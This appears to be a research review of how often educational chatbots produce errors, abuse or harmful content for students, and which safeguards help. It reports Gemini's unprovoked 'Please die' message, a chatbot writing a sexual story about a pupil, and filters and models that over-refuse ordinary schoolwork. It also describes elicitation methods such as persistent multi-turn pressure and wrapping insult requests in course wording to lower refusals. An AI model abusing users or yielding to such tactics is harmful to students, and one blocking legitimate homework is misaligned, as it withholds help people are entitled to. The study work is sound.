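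Errors in references are also the easiest for beginners to catch. A first-year student can find out whether an article exists without understanding the chemistry in it. Students have no comparable shortcut for spotting a plausible but wrong explanation of a reaction, so practice in checking references may not help them catch the kinds of errors that students in the statistics experiment missed.

Critique exercises, in which students find and correct mistakes in a worked answer, give students direct practice with explanations. Nagashima and colleagues cite earlier research in which students who worked through incorrect solutions sometimes understood a topic better than those who studied only correct ones. The gain from entirely wrong feedback in Steinbach and colleagues' experiment may have a similar cause. In critique exercises, however, students typically know that the solution contains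 a mistake, so they get practice in explaining errors but not in suspecting them, which a student using a chatbot has to do first.

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students designed their own chatbots in software that secretly inserted errors. A separate model graded each student's instructions to the chatbot for clarity, coherence and how specific their limits were. If any grade was low, the software rewrote the chatbot's reply to make it materially wrong while keeping it fluent and in the same style. Students could not turn this off, and nothing on the screen showed that it was happening. The errors stopped once their instructions no longer received low grades.

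This gives students realistic errors to find and rewards better instructions by making the errors disappear. Students might wrongly conclude that errors come from careless prompting and that a careful prompt makes checking unnecessary. In a real chatbot, clear instructions reduce some errors, but a well-written question about an obscure fact can still get a confident wrong answer.

None of these studies gave students a lesson in checking and then measured whether they caught more errors in new material. Such a test would need to mix right and wrong answers, because students can catch more errors just by becoming more suspicious. Suppose a student reads 20 answers, 5 of them wrong. Before a lesson, the student flags one wrong answer and one right one. Afterwards, the student flags four wrong answers and nine right ones. The student now detects 80% of the errors, up from 20%, but also rejects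 60% of the correct answers, up from about 7%. The student has become more suspicious but not much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Tiffany Li, who led the statistics experiments, suggested to Stevens News that instructors change when students use a chatbot, because it may be unsuitable when they first meet a concept and more useful later, when they know the basics and are revising for a test. Her suggestion fits the finding that learners with less prior knowledge lost more marks to the chatbot's errors. However, students who are new to a topic are also the most likely to want help.

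## How often does toxic output appear in ordinary student use?

In November 2024, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for homework on the difficulties of aging when it sent him a message addressed to "you, human". The message called him "a waste of time and resources" and a burden on society, and ended "Please die. Please." According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, his sister was beside him and said the message had frightened them both.

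Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this response broke its policies, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. In its statement, Google did not explain what had triggered the message or what it had changed. The sister thought "non-sensical" understated the danger, because the same message could push someone who was alone and considering self-harm "over the edge".

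The case proves that a mainstream chatbot can abuse a student asking about coursework. Calculating how often this happens would also require the number of replies Gemini sent to students in the same period and the number of abusive replies that nobody reported. The news story is consistent with Gemini having sent one such message or thousands.

Nobody has published a rate of toxic replies for students doing ordinary coursework with a general-purpose chatbot. The closest counts come from tutors built for schools and from the general public's conversations with chatbots.

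### Tutors built for schools

Levonian and Henkel (2024), in *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System*, studied chats between GPT-3.5 and pupils using Rori, a WhatsApp maths tutor mainly for low-income middle-school pupils in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. The chats took place before maths practice and were about the idea that ability grows with effort, not about the maths itself. Between February and May 2024, 8,168 pupils and the tutor exchanged 126,278 messages.

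OpenAI's Moderation service scored the messages from 0 to 1 in categories such as harassment, sexual content and self-harm. The highest score for any GPT-3.5 message was 0.044, and the researchers judged none of the GPT-3.5 messages they reviewed objectionable. The tutor sent about 72,000 of the messages, so if the checks missed nothing, the true rate of objectionable messages was probably below one in 24,000.

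That is a good result for Rori, but the design gave GPT-3.5 few chances to produce toxic output. The tutor opened the conversation, ended each message with a question and stopped after about ten turns. A filter checked every message from both the pupil and GPT-3.5. If it flagged a pupil's message, the software removed the message before GPT-3.5 replied, or ended the conversation if the message seemed to involve a serious risk. A student using ChatGPT to write an essay has a much longer and less predictable conversation.

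The pupils wrote worse things than the tutor did, though rarely. Of their 54,384 messages, 0.31% scored at least 0.1 in some category, mostly for harassment. The filter caught fewer than 8 in 10,000 messages. It classed only one as high risk, for self-harm, but that message contained violent language and no sign of self-harm.

Levonian and Henkel also looked at conversations in which a pupil's message came close to the filter's limits without crossing them. In 40 of these, the pupil wrote something that called for caution or correction, and in three, GPT-3.5 ignored it or gave an evasive reply. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 3% to 20%. A toxicity classifier would miss this kind of failure because the reply contains nothing rude.

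Teachers in the British trial of LearnLM, Google's teaching version of Gemini, also found no harmful or risky content in the 3,617 messages it drafted, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. This result is more reliable than the trial's count of factual errors, because a teacher reading a draft can easily miss a wrong number but is unlikely to send a pupil an insult unchanged. Even so, 3,617 messages can only show that the rate was probably below about one in 1,200, and only for short exchanges about a maths question that the pupil had just got wrong.

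### What pupils type when the chatbot is open

Pupils in Singapore used a chatbot with fewer limits. In *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) of Singapore's Government Technology Agency report reading 282 prompts from one science class and 26,525 from a general teaching chatbot that several teachers used. They later wrote a test of chatbots' refusals based partly on those prompts.

Some pupils swore at the chatbot or typed racist slurs. Others asked how to build a bomb, or how to stab a classmate or molest someone without breaking the law. One wrote, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" A filter that looks for words about suicide or injury would miss that question, though a teacher would want to know about it.

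The chatbot refused the question about molesting someone, but it listed pornographic websites when a pupil asked for them and wrote a sexual story about a person who was presumably another pupil. These two replies were harmful but not abusive, and the chatbot should have refused both requests. The Gemini message, by contrast, was abuse that the student had done nothing to invite. A single figure for "toxic output" can combine the two kinds, although of these, an ordinary student asking about homework is exposed only to the uninvited abuse.

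Khoo and colleagues analysed the logs qualitatively and did not report how many prompts or replies were unsafe, so their analysis gives no rate either. The logs had no student identifiers, so one student could have written many of the worst prompts. One teacher told them that inappropriate questions were far more frequent when pupils worked alone than in groups, where classmates would alert the teacher. Another noticed that pranksters soon got bored. Both comments suggest that a rate measured in a supervised lesson would not hold for the same pupils at home.

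### Conversations that people chose to share

The largest public counts of toxic replies across several chatbots cover all kinds of users, not just students. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations, dating from April 2023 to October 2025, that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and similar services had shared through public links. They checked the conversations for toxicity with OpenAI's Moderation service and Detoxify, a free classifier trained on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity.

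The table gives the percentage of conversations with at least one toxic reply from the chatbot.

| Chatbot | Conversations | Detoxify | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 14,415 | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| Claude | 946 | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 2.9% | 6.3% |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| All | 142,808 | 3.0% | 5.8% |

Both detectors flagged the highest share of conversations for Grok and the lowest for Perplexity. Perplexity is mainly a search tool, and its users mostly asked for information in short conversations, which gives fewer chances for a toxic reply. Claude's figures are based on only a few dozen flagged conversations. Overall, Detoxify flagged 1.6% of replies and OpenAI's service flagged 3.2%.

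These figures don't measure how often students meet abuse while studying, because they come from conversations that users chose to share. People share conversations that amused, impressed or shocked them, which could raise the measured rate, and keep embarrassing ones to themselves, which could lower it. Nobody knows which effect is stronger. The conversations also include fiction, role play and questions about relationships. Yan and colleagues sorted users' messages by topic, including tutoring, but did not report toxicity for each topic.

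They did find that chatbots' replies tended to be more toxic in conversations where the user's messages were more toxic. For each conversation, they averaged the toxicity scores of the user's messages and of the chatbot's replies. The rank correlation between the two averages was between 0.45 and 0.66 for every chatbot, with either detector. Part of this may come from the subject, since a conversation about a murder trial will tend to score higher on both sides. Either way, a student who asks politely about photosynthesis probably gets toxic replies much less often than the average user in the table.

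### Why two detectors disagree

OpenAI's service flagged about twice as many conversations for toxic replies as Detoxify did, but Detoxify flagged more of the users' messages (4.1% versus 2.9%). Yan and colleagues think Detoxify may be better tuned to how users write, and OpenAI's service to how chatbots write.

The detectors also measure different things. Detoxify scores rudeness, obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on someone's identity. OpenAI's categories include sexual content, violence and self-harm, which a text can describe in polite language. OpenAI's service might therefore flag a history answer about a massacre when Detoxify does not, and Detoxify alone might flag a student's message that swears at a broken program.

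The measured rate of toxic messages also depends on the cut-off. Yan and colleagues counted a message as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.1, to match an earlier study, whereas OpenAI's service applied its own limits. A score just above 0.1 is near the harmless end of the scale, and many readers would probably not object to such a message. Detoxify handles only some languages, so its percentages cover 73% of the conversations, while OpenAI's cover all of them.

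The measured rate ranges from 3.0% to 5.8%, depending on the detector. The true rate could lie outside this range, because false alarms may make up most of the flags from either detector.

### Counts from ChatGPT's own traffic

Some OpenAI staff have published counts from company records that outside researchers lack. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, mainly to predict how often a new model would misbehave. They checked the predictions against what happened after release. They had GPT-5 judge replies against written descriptions of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The next table gives the measured rates for five of them, per 100,000 replies, in the "Thinking" version of each model.

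| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Harassment appeared in about one in 1,600 GPT-5.4 replies and hate in about one in 2,600. Rates did not fall steadily from model to model, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5 in most categories, although it probably makes fewer errors on coursework. Some of the variation may not be due to the models, because Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more while a single model was in use than they changed when the next model arrived.

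These rates are far below those for shared conversations. Together, the eleven kinds of forbidden content that the team tracked appeared in at most 0.31% of GPT-5.4's replies, about a tenth of the 3.2% that OpenAI's Moderation service flagged in the shared conversations. The users, models and graders all differ, so the gap does not mean that chatbots became ten times safer. A language model that reads a reply in context will probably raise fewer false alarms than a classifier.

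The ChatGPT rates are also far lower than those in tests built from difficult prompts. In one such test, GPT-5.4 gave an unacceptable reply to 21% of the harassment prompts, more than 300 times its rate in ordinary traffic.

Even so, these rates are not specific to students, because Williams and colleagues did not count schoolwork separately from OpenAI's other traffic. They also left out conversations with attached files, such as worksheets or draft essays, as well as temporary chats and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The harassment count presumably includes insults that users asked for, such as a cruel joke about a colleague.

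In a university course described below, the average student sent a chatbot 83 messages. If each reply had the general 0.063% chance of containing harassment, roughly 5% of students who sent that many messages would see it at least once (1 − 0.99937⁸³). If most harassing replies go to people who ask for them, the figure for everyone else is much smaller, but nobody outside the company can work out how much smaller.

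### Logs of coursework without a toxicity count

Several research teams and companies have conversations that could show how often toxic output appears in ordinary student use, but they have measured other things. For *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 900 conversations between February 2025 and July 2026 in which students and others used 35 chatbots that college teachers had set up. Most of these chatbots ran on Claude and the rest on GPT models. The team's list of 29 failures covers false content, skipped steps, misread students and poor teaching, but not abuse. The chatbots gave incorrect content in 10.1% of the conversations and skipped a step that the teacher had required in 53.8%. The study gives no figure for toxic replies, so their frequency in these conversations is unknown.

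OpenAI has published similar figures on younger users. In October 2026 it said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These figures cover how long teenagers use the chatbot but not what it writes to them.

The closest match to ordinary coursework is a set of conversations from an artificial intelligence course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. McNichols, Ikram and Lan (2025), in *The StudyChat Dataset*, gave students a copy of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4o-mini, then the model behind the free version, with no course documents and no instructions to teach. In the autumn 2024 and spring 2025 semesters, 203 students sent it 16,851 messages about their programming assignments. The researchers labelled each message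 by purpose, such as asking for code or checking an answer, and only 250 (1.5%) were off topic.

The researchers did not count toxic replies, but they have released the conversations, so anyone could. If a careful reader found none, the true rate for that course would probably be below one in 5,600 replies. The students knew the researchers were recording them and may have been more polite than usual, and GPT-4o-mini is now an old model. Measuring the rate for the chatbots students use today would require a new collection of conversations, with about 300,000 replies to detect abuse as rare as one reply in 100,000.

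## How much harmful content can be drawn out, and which safeguards reduce it?

Elicitation tests give much higher rates of harmful replies than ordinary use does, sometimes above 80%. These rates are easy to mistake for the risk to a student who is simply studying, which depends on two numbers:

harmful replies per message = share of messages that seek harmful content × share of those requests that succeed

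If one student message in 1,000 sought harmful content and 15% of those requests succeeded, about 1.5 messages in 10,000 would bring a harmful reply. Elicitation tests measure only the success rate, not how often students make such requests. Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) state in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* that they did not try to estimate how common unsafe replies are. This calculation leaves out abuse that nobody asked for, such as Gemini's message to the Michigan student. The tests would almost never detect it, because nearly all their requests seek something harmful.

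The success rate depends on which model writes the requests. Park and colleagues had four language models write requests for the same 260 school scenarios and sent them to the same six open models. The average share of unsafe answers was 41.0% when Gemini-3.5-Flash wrote the requests and 21.8% when DeepSeek-R1 did. The ranking of the tested models changed too. Gemma-4-12B-it looked much safer than InternVL3.5-8B on Gemini's requests (13.8% unsafe versus 44.9%), but slightly less safe on requests from Grok-4.3 (21.0% versus 18.3%).

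### Requests for insults

Taneja and colleagues tested for toxic output by sending 20 requests for insults to Jill Watson, their course tutor, and to OpenAI's Assistants service, both running on GPT-3.5. They then sent 40 versions that combined the request for an insult with a question about an artificial intelligence course. They collected three replies to each request and scored them with Perspective API.

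| System | Requests | Declined | Average toxicity | Highest toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jill Watson | Plain insults | 98% | 2.7% | 45.6% |
| Jill Watson | Tied to the course | 82% | 3.2% | 32.2% |
| OpenAI Assistants | Plain insults | 68% | 7.9% | 42.7% |
| OpenAI Assistants | Tied to the course | 5% | 6.4% | 65.4% |

Both systems refused less often when requests used course wording, but the drop was far larger in the Assistants service. Jill Watson's sorting step easily classes a plain request for an insult as irrelevant to the course, but one that includes a course question is harder to sort. Jill Watson is also instructed to be polite, and it runs OpenAI's Moderation filter on both the student's message and its own answer. Taneja and colleagues tested these measures together, so it's unclear from the results how much each one contributed.

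The average toxicity barely changed, partly because replies to the course-related requests were more than twice as long, and the useful text diluted any insult. Taneja and colleagues therefore also scored the most toxic sentence in each reply. The average of those scores rose from 5.0% to 9.4% for Jill Watson and from 11.4% to 14.0% for the Assistants service. So even when the Assistants service went along with a request, most people would usually not call the reply toxic.

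The highest score comes from a single reply, so it is much less reliable than the average. Jill Watson declined the plain requests in all but about one of 60 replies, and that one probably produced its highest score, 45.6%. Jill Watson's predecessor filled in fixed templates and could not produce an insult. Taneja and colleagues call the predecessor arguably the safest of the systems, but it answered only about a quarter of course questions acceptably.

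### Harmful requests inside schoolwork

Park and colleagues' *EduZone*, from August 2026, covers more models and more kinds of harm. They combined school topics, 28 specific risks, and ways students and teachers use chatbots, then used votes from three language models to select 2,639 plausible scenarios. They turned each scenario into a single request, a conversation written in advance, and an adaptive conversation of up to five turns. They counted an answer as unsafe if it supplied the harmful content, even with a warning.

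| Model | Single request | Prepared conversation | Adaptive conversation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 7.3% | 10.4% | 16.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B-it | 12.0% | 14.8% | 28.6% | 18.3% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 25.7% | 26.6% | 37.0% | 29.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 26.0% | 32.1% | 44.5% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 25.1% | 32.5% | 55.8% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.8% | 32.3% | 54.1% | 39.0% |
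| InternVL3.5-8B | 40.3% | 54.5% | 67.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.2% | 57.4% | 67.4% | 55.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B-Instruct | 39.7% | 62.8% | 83.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.2% | 59.0% | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| Average | 29.9% | 38.3% | 53.6% | 40.5% |

Most of these models are small. Six are open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a size a university can run on its own computers. The *EduGuard* tutor runs on one of them, Llama 3.1 8B. The tutor's checks might block many of the unsafe answers the model gives without them, but EduZone did not test tutors. A university that moves students from a leading commercial chatbot to a small local model may therefore need to add safeguards as well as course documents.

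Park and colleagues also switched reasoning off and capped answers at 300 tokens (about 225 words). Students using a current chatbot often get longer answers from a model that reasons first, so their risk could be higher or lower. A longer answer has room for more harmful detail but also for a warning, and reasoning may make a model more likely to detect a hidden aim or more likely to comply.

The overall rates also mix very different harms. The next table gives the average across the ten models for each category.

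| Category | Single request | Adaptive conversation | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic misconduct by students | 71.4% | 93.0% | 80.3% |
| Excessive cognitive load | 68.0% | 77.6% | 72.9% |
| Misinformation | 36.9% | 46.3% | 43.8% |
| Harmful content | 14.9% | 59.8% | 33.3% |
| Bias and hate speech | 12.3% | 49.7% | 28.3% |
| Privacy and data misuse | 6.8% | 33.4% | 16.8% |

Academic misconduct has the highest rate of any category, but it is not toxicity. It includes writing an essay for a student to hand in, and that essay may be polite. Excessive cognitive load means material too dense or advanced for the learner. Misinformation covers false content that a user asked for, such as an invented quotation for a lesson, so its 43.8% rate is weak evidence of how often a chatbot misleads a student who wants the truth.

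The categories relevant to toxic output are harmful content and hate speech. Averaged over ten models, the rate within harmful content was highest for cyber misuse (41.3%) and lowest for sexual content (19.7%). It was 36.6% for inappropriate language, 35.7% for substance use and 33.8% for self-harm. The four categories that a parent might worry about most are not the ones that raise the overall rate.

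### Persistence

Harmful content appeared in 59.8% of adaptive conversations, four times the 14.9% rate for single requests. Part of the increase arises because Park and colleagues counted a conversation as unsafe if any reply to a risky message was unsafe, and a conversation could contain up to five such messages. If each reply had an independent 14.9% chance of being unsafe, five replies would include at least one unsafe answer 55% of the time (1 − 0.851⁵). Repeated chances could therefore explain most of the increase, even if the models never became more willing to help as the conversation went on.

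*SAFE-Teen* (2026) provides better evidence that pressure itself matters. It compared matched versions of teenagers' mental-health conversations with 18 chatbots. When the teenager pushed back after a chatbot set a limit, the failure rate on requests for help with substance misuse rose by 11.9 percentage points. An instruction telling the chatbot to take account of teenage users reduced that increase to 4.0 points. For mental-health diagnosis, the instruction reduced the increase only from 11.8 points to 9.9. These conversations were not about schoolwork, but students can push back against a chatbot's limits in the same way.

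*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) also found more failures in longer conversations, but it focuses mainly on poor teaching, such as giving away answers.

### When a refusal counts as success

Khoo and colleagues used the strictest rule for a good reply, which is that the chatbot must refuse. Their *MinorBench*, from March 2025, contains 299 questions that they considered unsafe for a chatbot to answer for a child, on danger, sex, profanity, hate, self-harm and substance use. They tested six models with four sets of instructions, each adding to the one before. The table gives the share of questions refused.

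| Model | Teaching assistant for children | Maths tutor for 12-year-olds | Also ignore irrelevant questions | Also keep answers safe for a 12-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 56% | 97% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 71% | 96% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 31% | 93% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29% | 66% | 87% | 67% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 29% | 77% | 44% |
| R1 distilled (Llama 3.3 70B) | 6% | 17% | 22% | 19% |

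Telling a model that it was an assistant for children did little. With only that instruction, five of the six models answered every question about substance use. The instruction to ignore irrelevant questions had a much larger effect, but this doesn't show that the models recognised danger. They were set up as maths tutors, so the instruction covered anything that wasn't maths, and they would presumably have refused a question about the causes of the First World War as well. The instruction suits a tutor for one subject but would make a general homework assistant useless.

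The last instruction, to keep answers safe and appropriate, made every model refuse less often. The scoring method makes it unclear whether this was a failure. Khoo and colleagues counted a reply as safe if it declined or sent the child to someone better qualified, and as unsafe if it engaged with the question. But some of the questions were innocent ones about relationships or everyday hazards. A reply that explained a hazard in suitable words and told the child to stay away would have been scored as unsafe.

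o3-mini and the distilled R1, the two reasoning models, refused less than the others under the three stricter sets of instructions. This is one reason not to assume that EduZone's models would have been safer with reasoning switched on, although both are now old models.

*EduGuardBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted refusals and graded their quality. It tested 14 models on 801 requests, 676 for general harms and 125 for academic misconduct. Each request came with instructions designed to weaken the model's safeguards. A student using an ordinary chatbot would not normally have such instructions in place. The share of replies that gave real help with the harmful request ranged from 27.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 81.6% for DeepSeek-V3, with GPT-4o at 42.8%. DeepSeek-V3 judged all the replies, including its own, but its verdicts agreed well with people's on 200 examples (κ = 0.88).

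Larger models were not consistently safer. Among the reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, the harmful rate was 60.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 75.2% for the 32-billion model and 70.0% for the 235-billion one.

Jiang and colleagues found that safer models more often gave an "educational refusal", which explains the real-world harm or the ethical principle involved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 64.5% of its replies and DeepSeek-V3 in 14.5%. The researchers treat this as a sign that advanced safety includes teaching. But these rates are shares of all replies, so a model that helps with most harmful requests will have a low rate even if it explains every refusal. Among refusals only, about 89% of Claude's and 80% of DeepSeek-V3's were educational. The share was 73% for GPT-4o and 100% for GLM-Z1-9B, which gave harmful help 79.0% of the time. The evidence that safer models refuse in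 a more instructive way is therefore weak.

Another part of *EduGuardBench* comes closer to measuring unprovoked abuse. It gave the models 2,636 ordinary student situations and asked which of several possible teacher replies were suitable. Offensive replies, such as humiliating or condescending ones, made up between 6% and 16% of the models' wrong choices. The models chose replies from a list instead of writing them, so these figures don't show how often the models would abuse students.

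Refusing a question without offering guidance can also be a failure, because a child who asks about self-harm, for example, misses a chance to learn whom to talk to. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. When nothing showed that the user was a child, a language model acting as judge marked 25.1% of the replies as refusals without guidance. For questions about self-harm, the share was 83.8%.

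Stating the child's age in the instructions raised every model's score, by an average of 1.67 points on a five-point scale. Hints in the child's own wording helped less, and they raised the share of replies that the judge marked as factually inaccurate from 3.4% to 7.6%, possibly because the models oversimplified their explanations.

A model can have a low rate of unsafe answers without refusing requests outright. GPT-5.6-Luna, the safest model in EduZone, refused none outright. In 88.6% of cases it avoided the harmful part and offered something useful instead, such as help with the underlying topic. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 28% of requests outright but gave unsafe answers more than three times as often as GPT-5.6-Luna.

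### Filters and safety instructions

A school that can't choose a safer model can add a filter, a second model that blocks student messages and chatbot answers that look unsafe. A cheaper option is to add safety instructions to the chatbot. Park and colleagues compared both on 260 scenarios, spread evenly over the six categories of risk. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers across all ten models.

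| Safeguard | All risks | Harmful content | Bias and hate | Academic misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 31.5% | 28.1% | 53.8% |
| Instruction: educational assistant | 37.9% | 28.4% | 25.9% | 48.0% |
| The same, plus "be safe and appropriate" | 29.5% | 18.2% | 17.1% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a list of educational risks | 23.0% | 14.1% | 12.0% | 32.5% |
| ShieldGemma filter | 35.6% | 20.8% | 2.1% | 53.8% |
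| Qwen3Guard filter | 23.5% | 6.4% | 0.9% | 39.9% |
| ShieldGemma with the list of risks | 11.7% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 16.9% |

Telling the models that they were teaching assistants reduced unsafe answers by only about four percentage points on average, and two of the ten models did slightly worse. A list of specific risks worked much better, both as an instruction and in a filter. When Park and colleagues replaced the four built-in safety rules of Google's ShieldGemma filter with their 28 educational risks, the unsafe rate fell from 35.6% to 11.7%.

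Qwen3Guard, a general filter made by Alibaba, has no educational rules, but it cut harmful content from 31.5% to 6.4% and hate speech to below 1%. The special list of educational rules improved on this by a few points. Most of the list's benefit came from catching academic misconduct, misinformation and overly dense material, which general filters aren't designed to catch, so the overall rate overstates its effect on toxic output. A school concerned mainly with abusive or dangerous text would get most of the protection from a good general filter.

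Filters also worked much better on single requests than on persistent users. With the best filter, the unsafe rate was 3.6% for single requests and 28.0% for adaptive conversations. A filter based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, using the same list, had a lower unsafe rate in adaptive conversations (23.9%) but a higher one on single requests.

Switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.6-Luna reduced unsafe answers about as much as adding the best filter to GPT-4o-mini. In the same 260 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini gave unsafe answers 56.4% of the time with no safeguard and 12.1% with the filter. GPT-5.6-Luna gave them 13.8% of the time with no safeguard and 6.4% with the same filter.

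These percentages don't measure how often the safeguards block students' legitimate questions. A filter that blocked every message would score 0%, and Park and colleagues did not run the full comparison of filters on harmless schoolwork. There is reason to expect some wrongful blocking, because the adapted ShieldGemma checks a message against each of the 28 risks and blocks it if any one score passes 0.5. If each check wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate messages and the errors were independent, the filter would block 13% of legitimate messages (1 − 0.995²⁸) before checking any answers. Real errors overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but each risk added to the list gives the filter another chance to block a legitimate message.

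Park and colleagues set a false-alarm rate for only one safeguard, which rejects messages with improbable wording. They chose its cut-off to reject 5% of harmless educational messages. It lowered the unsafe rate by only 1.1 points, because harmful requests written as schoolwork are worded much like ordinary schoolwork requests. In the University of Massachusetts Amherst course, a 5% false-alarm rate would block about 840 student messages, or four per student.

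### Blocked schoolwork

School subjects include drugs, sex, war and slavery, so a safeguard triggered by a topic will sometimes block homework. Ersoz and colleagues tested this on a ChatGPT account set up for a child with parental controls on. The rate of harmful answers was close to zero in most of the seven areas they tried, and low but measurable for sexual content and health advice. The older models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o gave more harmful answers.

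The same account often blocked harmless educational questions, including anatomy homework, historical analysis that quoted slurs, and basic advice on avoiding hackers. Blocking was most common when a question contained a keyword from a forbidden category, even if its educational purpose was clear. The parents' account received no notice of these blocks.

Questions about war can also trigger safeguards. In *EducationQ* (2025), a test of how well models teach, OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini repeatedly returned nothing for a question about political divisions during the Vietnam War. The researchers thought OpenAI's content moderation was the likely cause. An empty reply is worse for a student than a refusal because it gives no hint that rewording the question might help.

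*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 refused prompts based on encyclopedia topics such as "History of abortion" and "Abortion in the United States". Some refusals cited dangerous procedural details, which a history essay would not need. The researchers ran "History of abortion" 100 times, along with an unrelated topic for comparison, and concluded that a single try reveals little about how a chatbot handles topics near the limit of what it allows. If two classmates ask the same question on the same day, only one might get an answer.

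These cases show that chatbots have blocked ordinary schoolwork, but not how often they block students' legitimate questions about drugs, sex education, war or slavery. Researchers could measure this by putting a fixed set of such questions to a chatbot many times, with and without each safeguard. Taneja and colleagues acknowledge that Jill Watson's sorting step, which rejected nearly all the requests for insults, may also reject questions that belong to the course.
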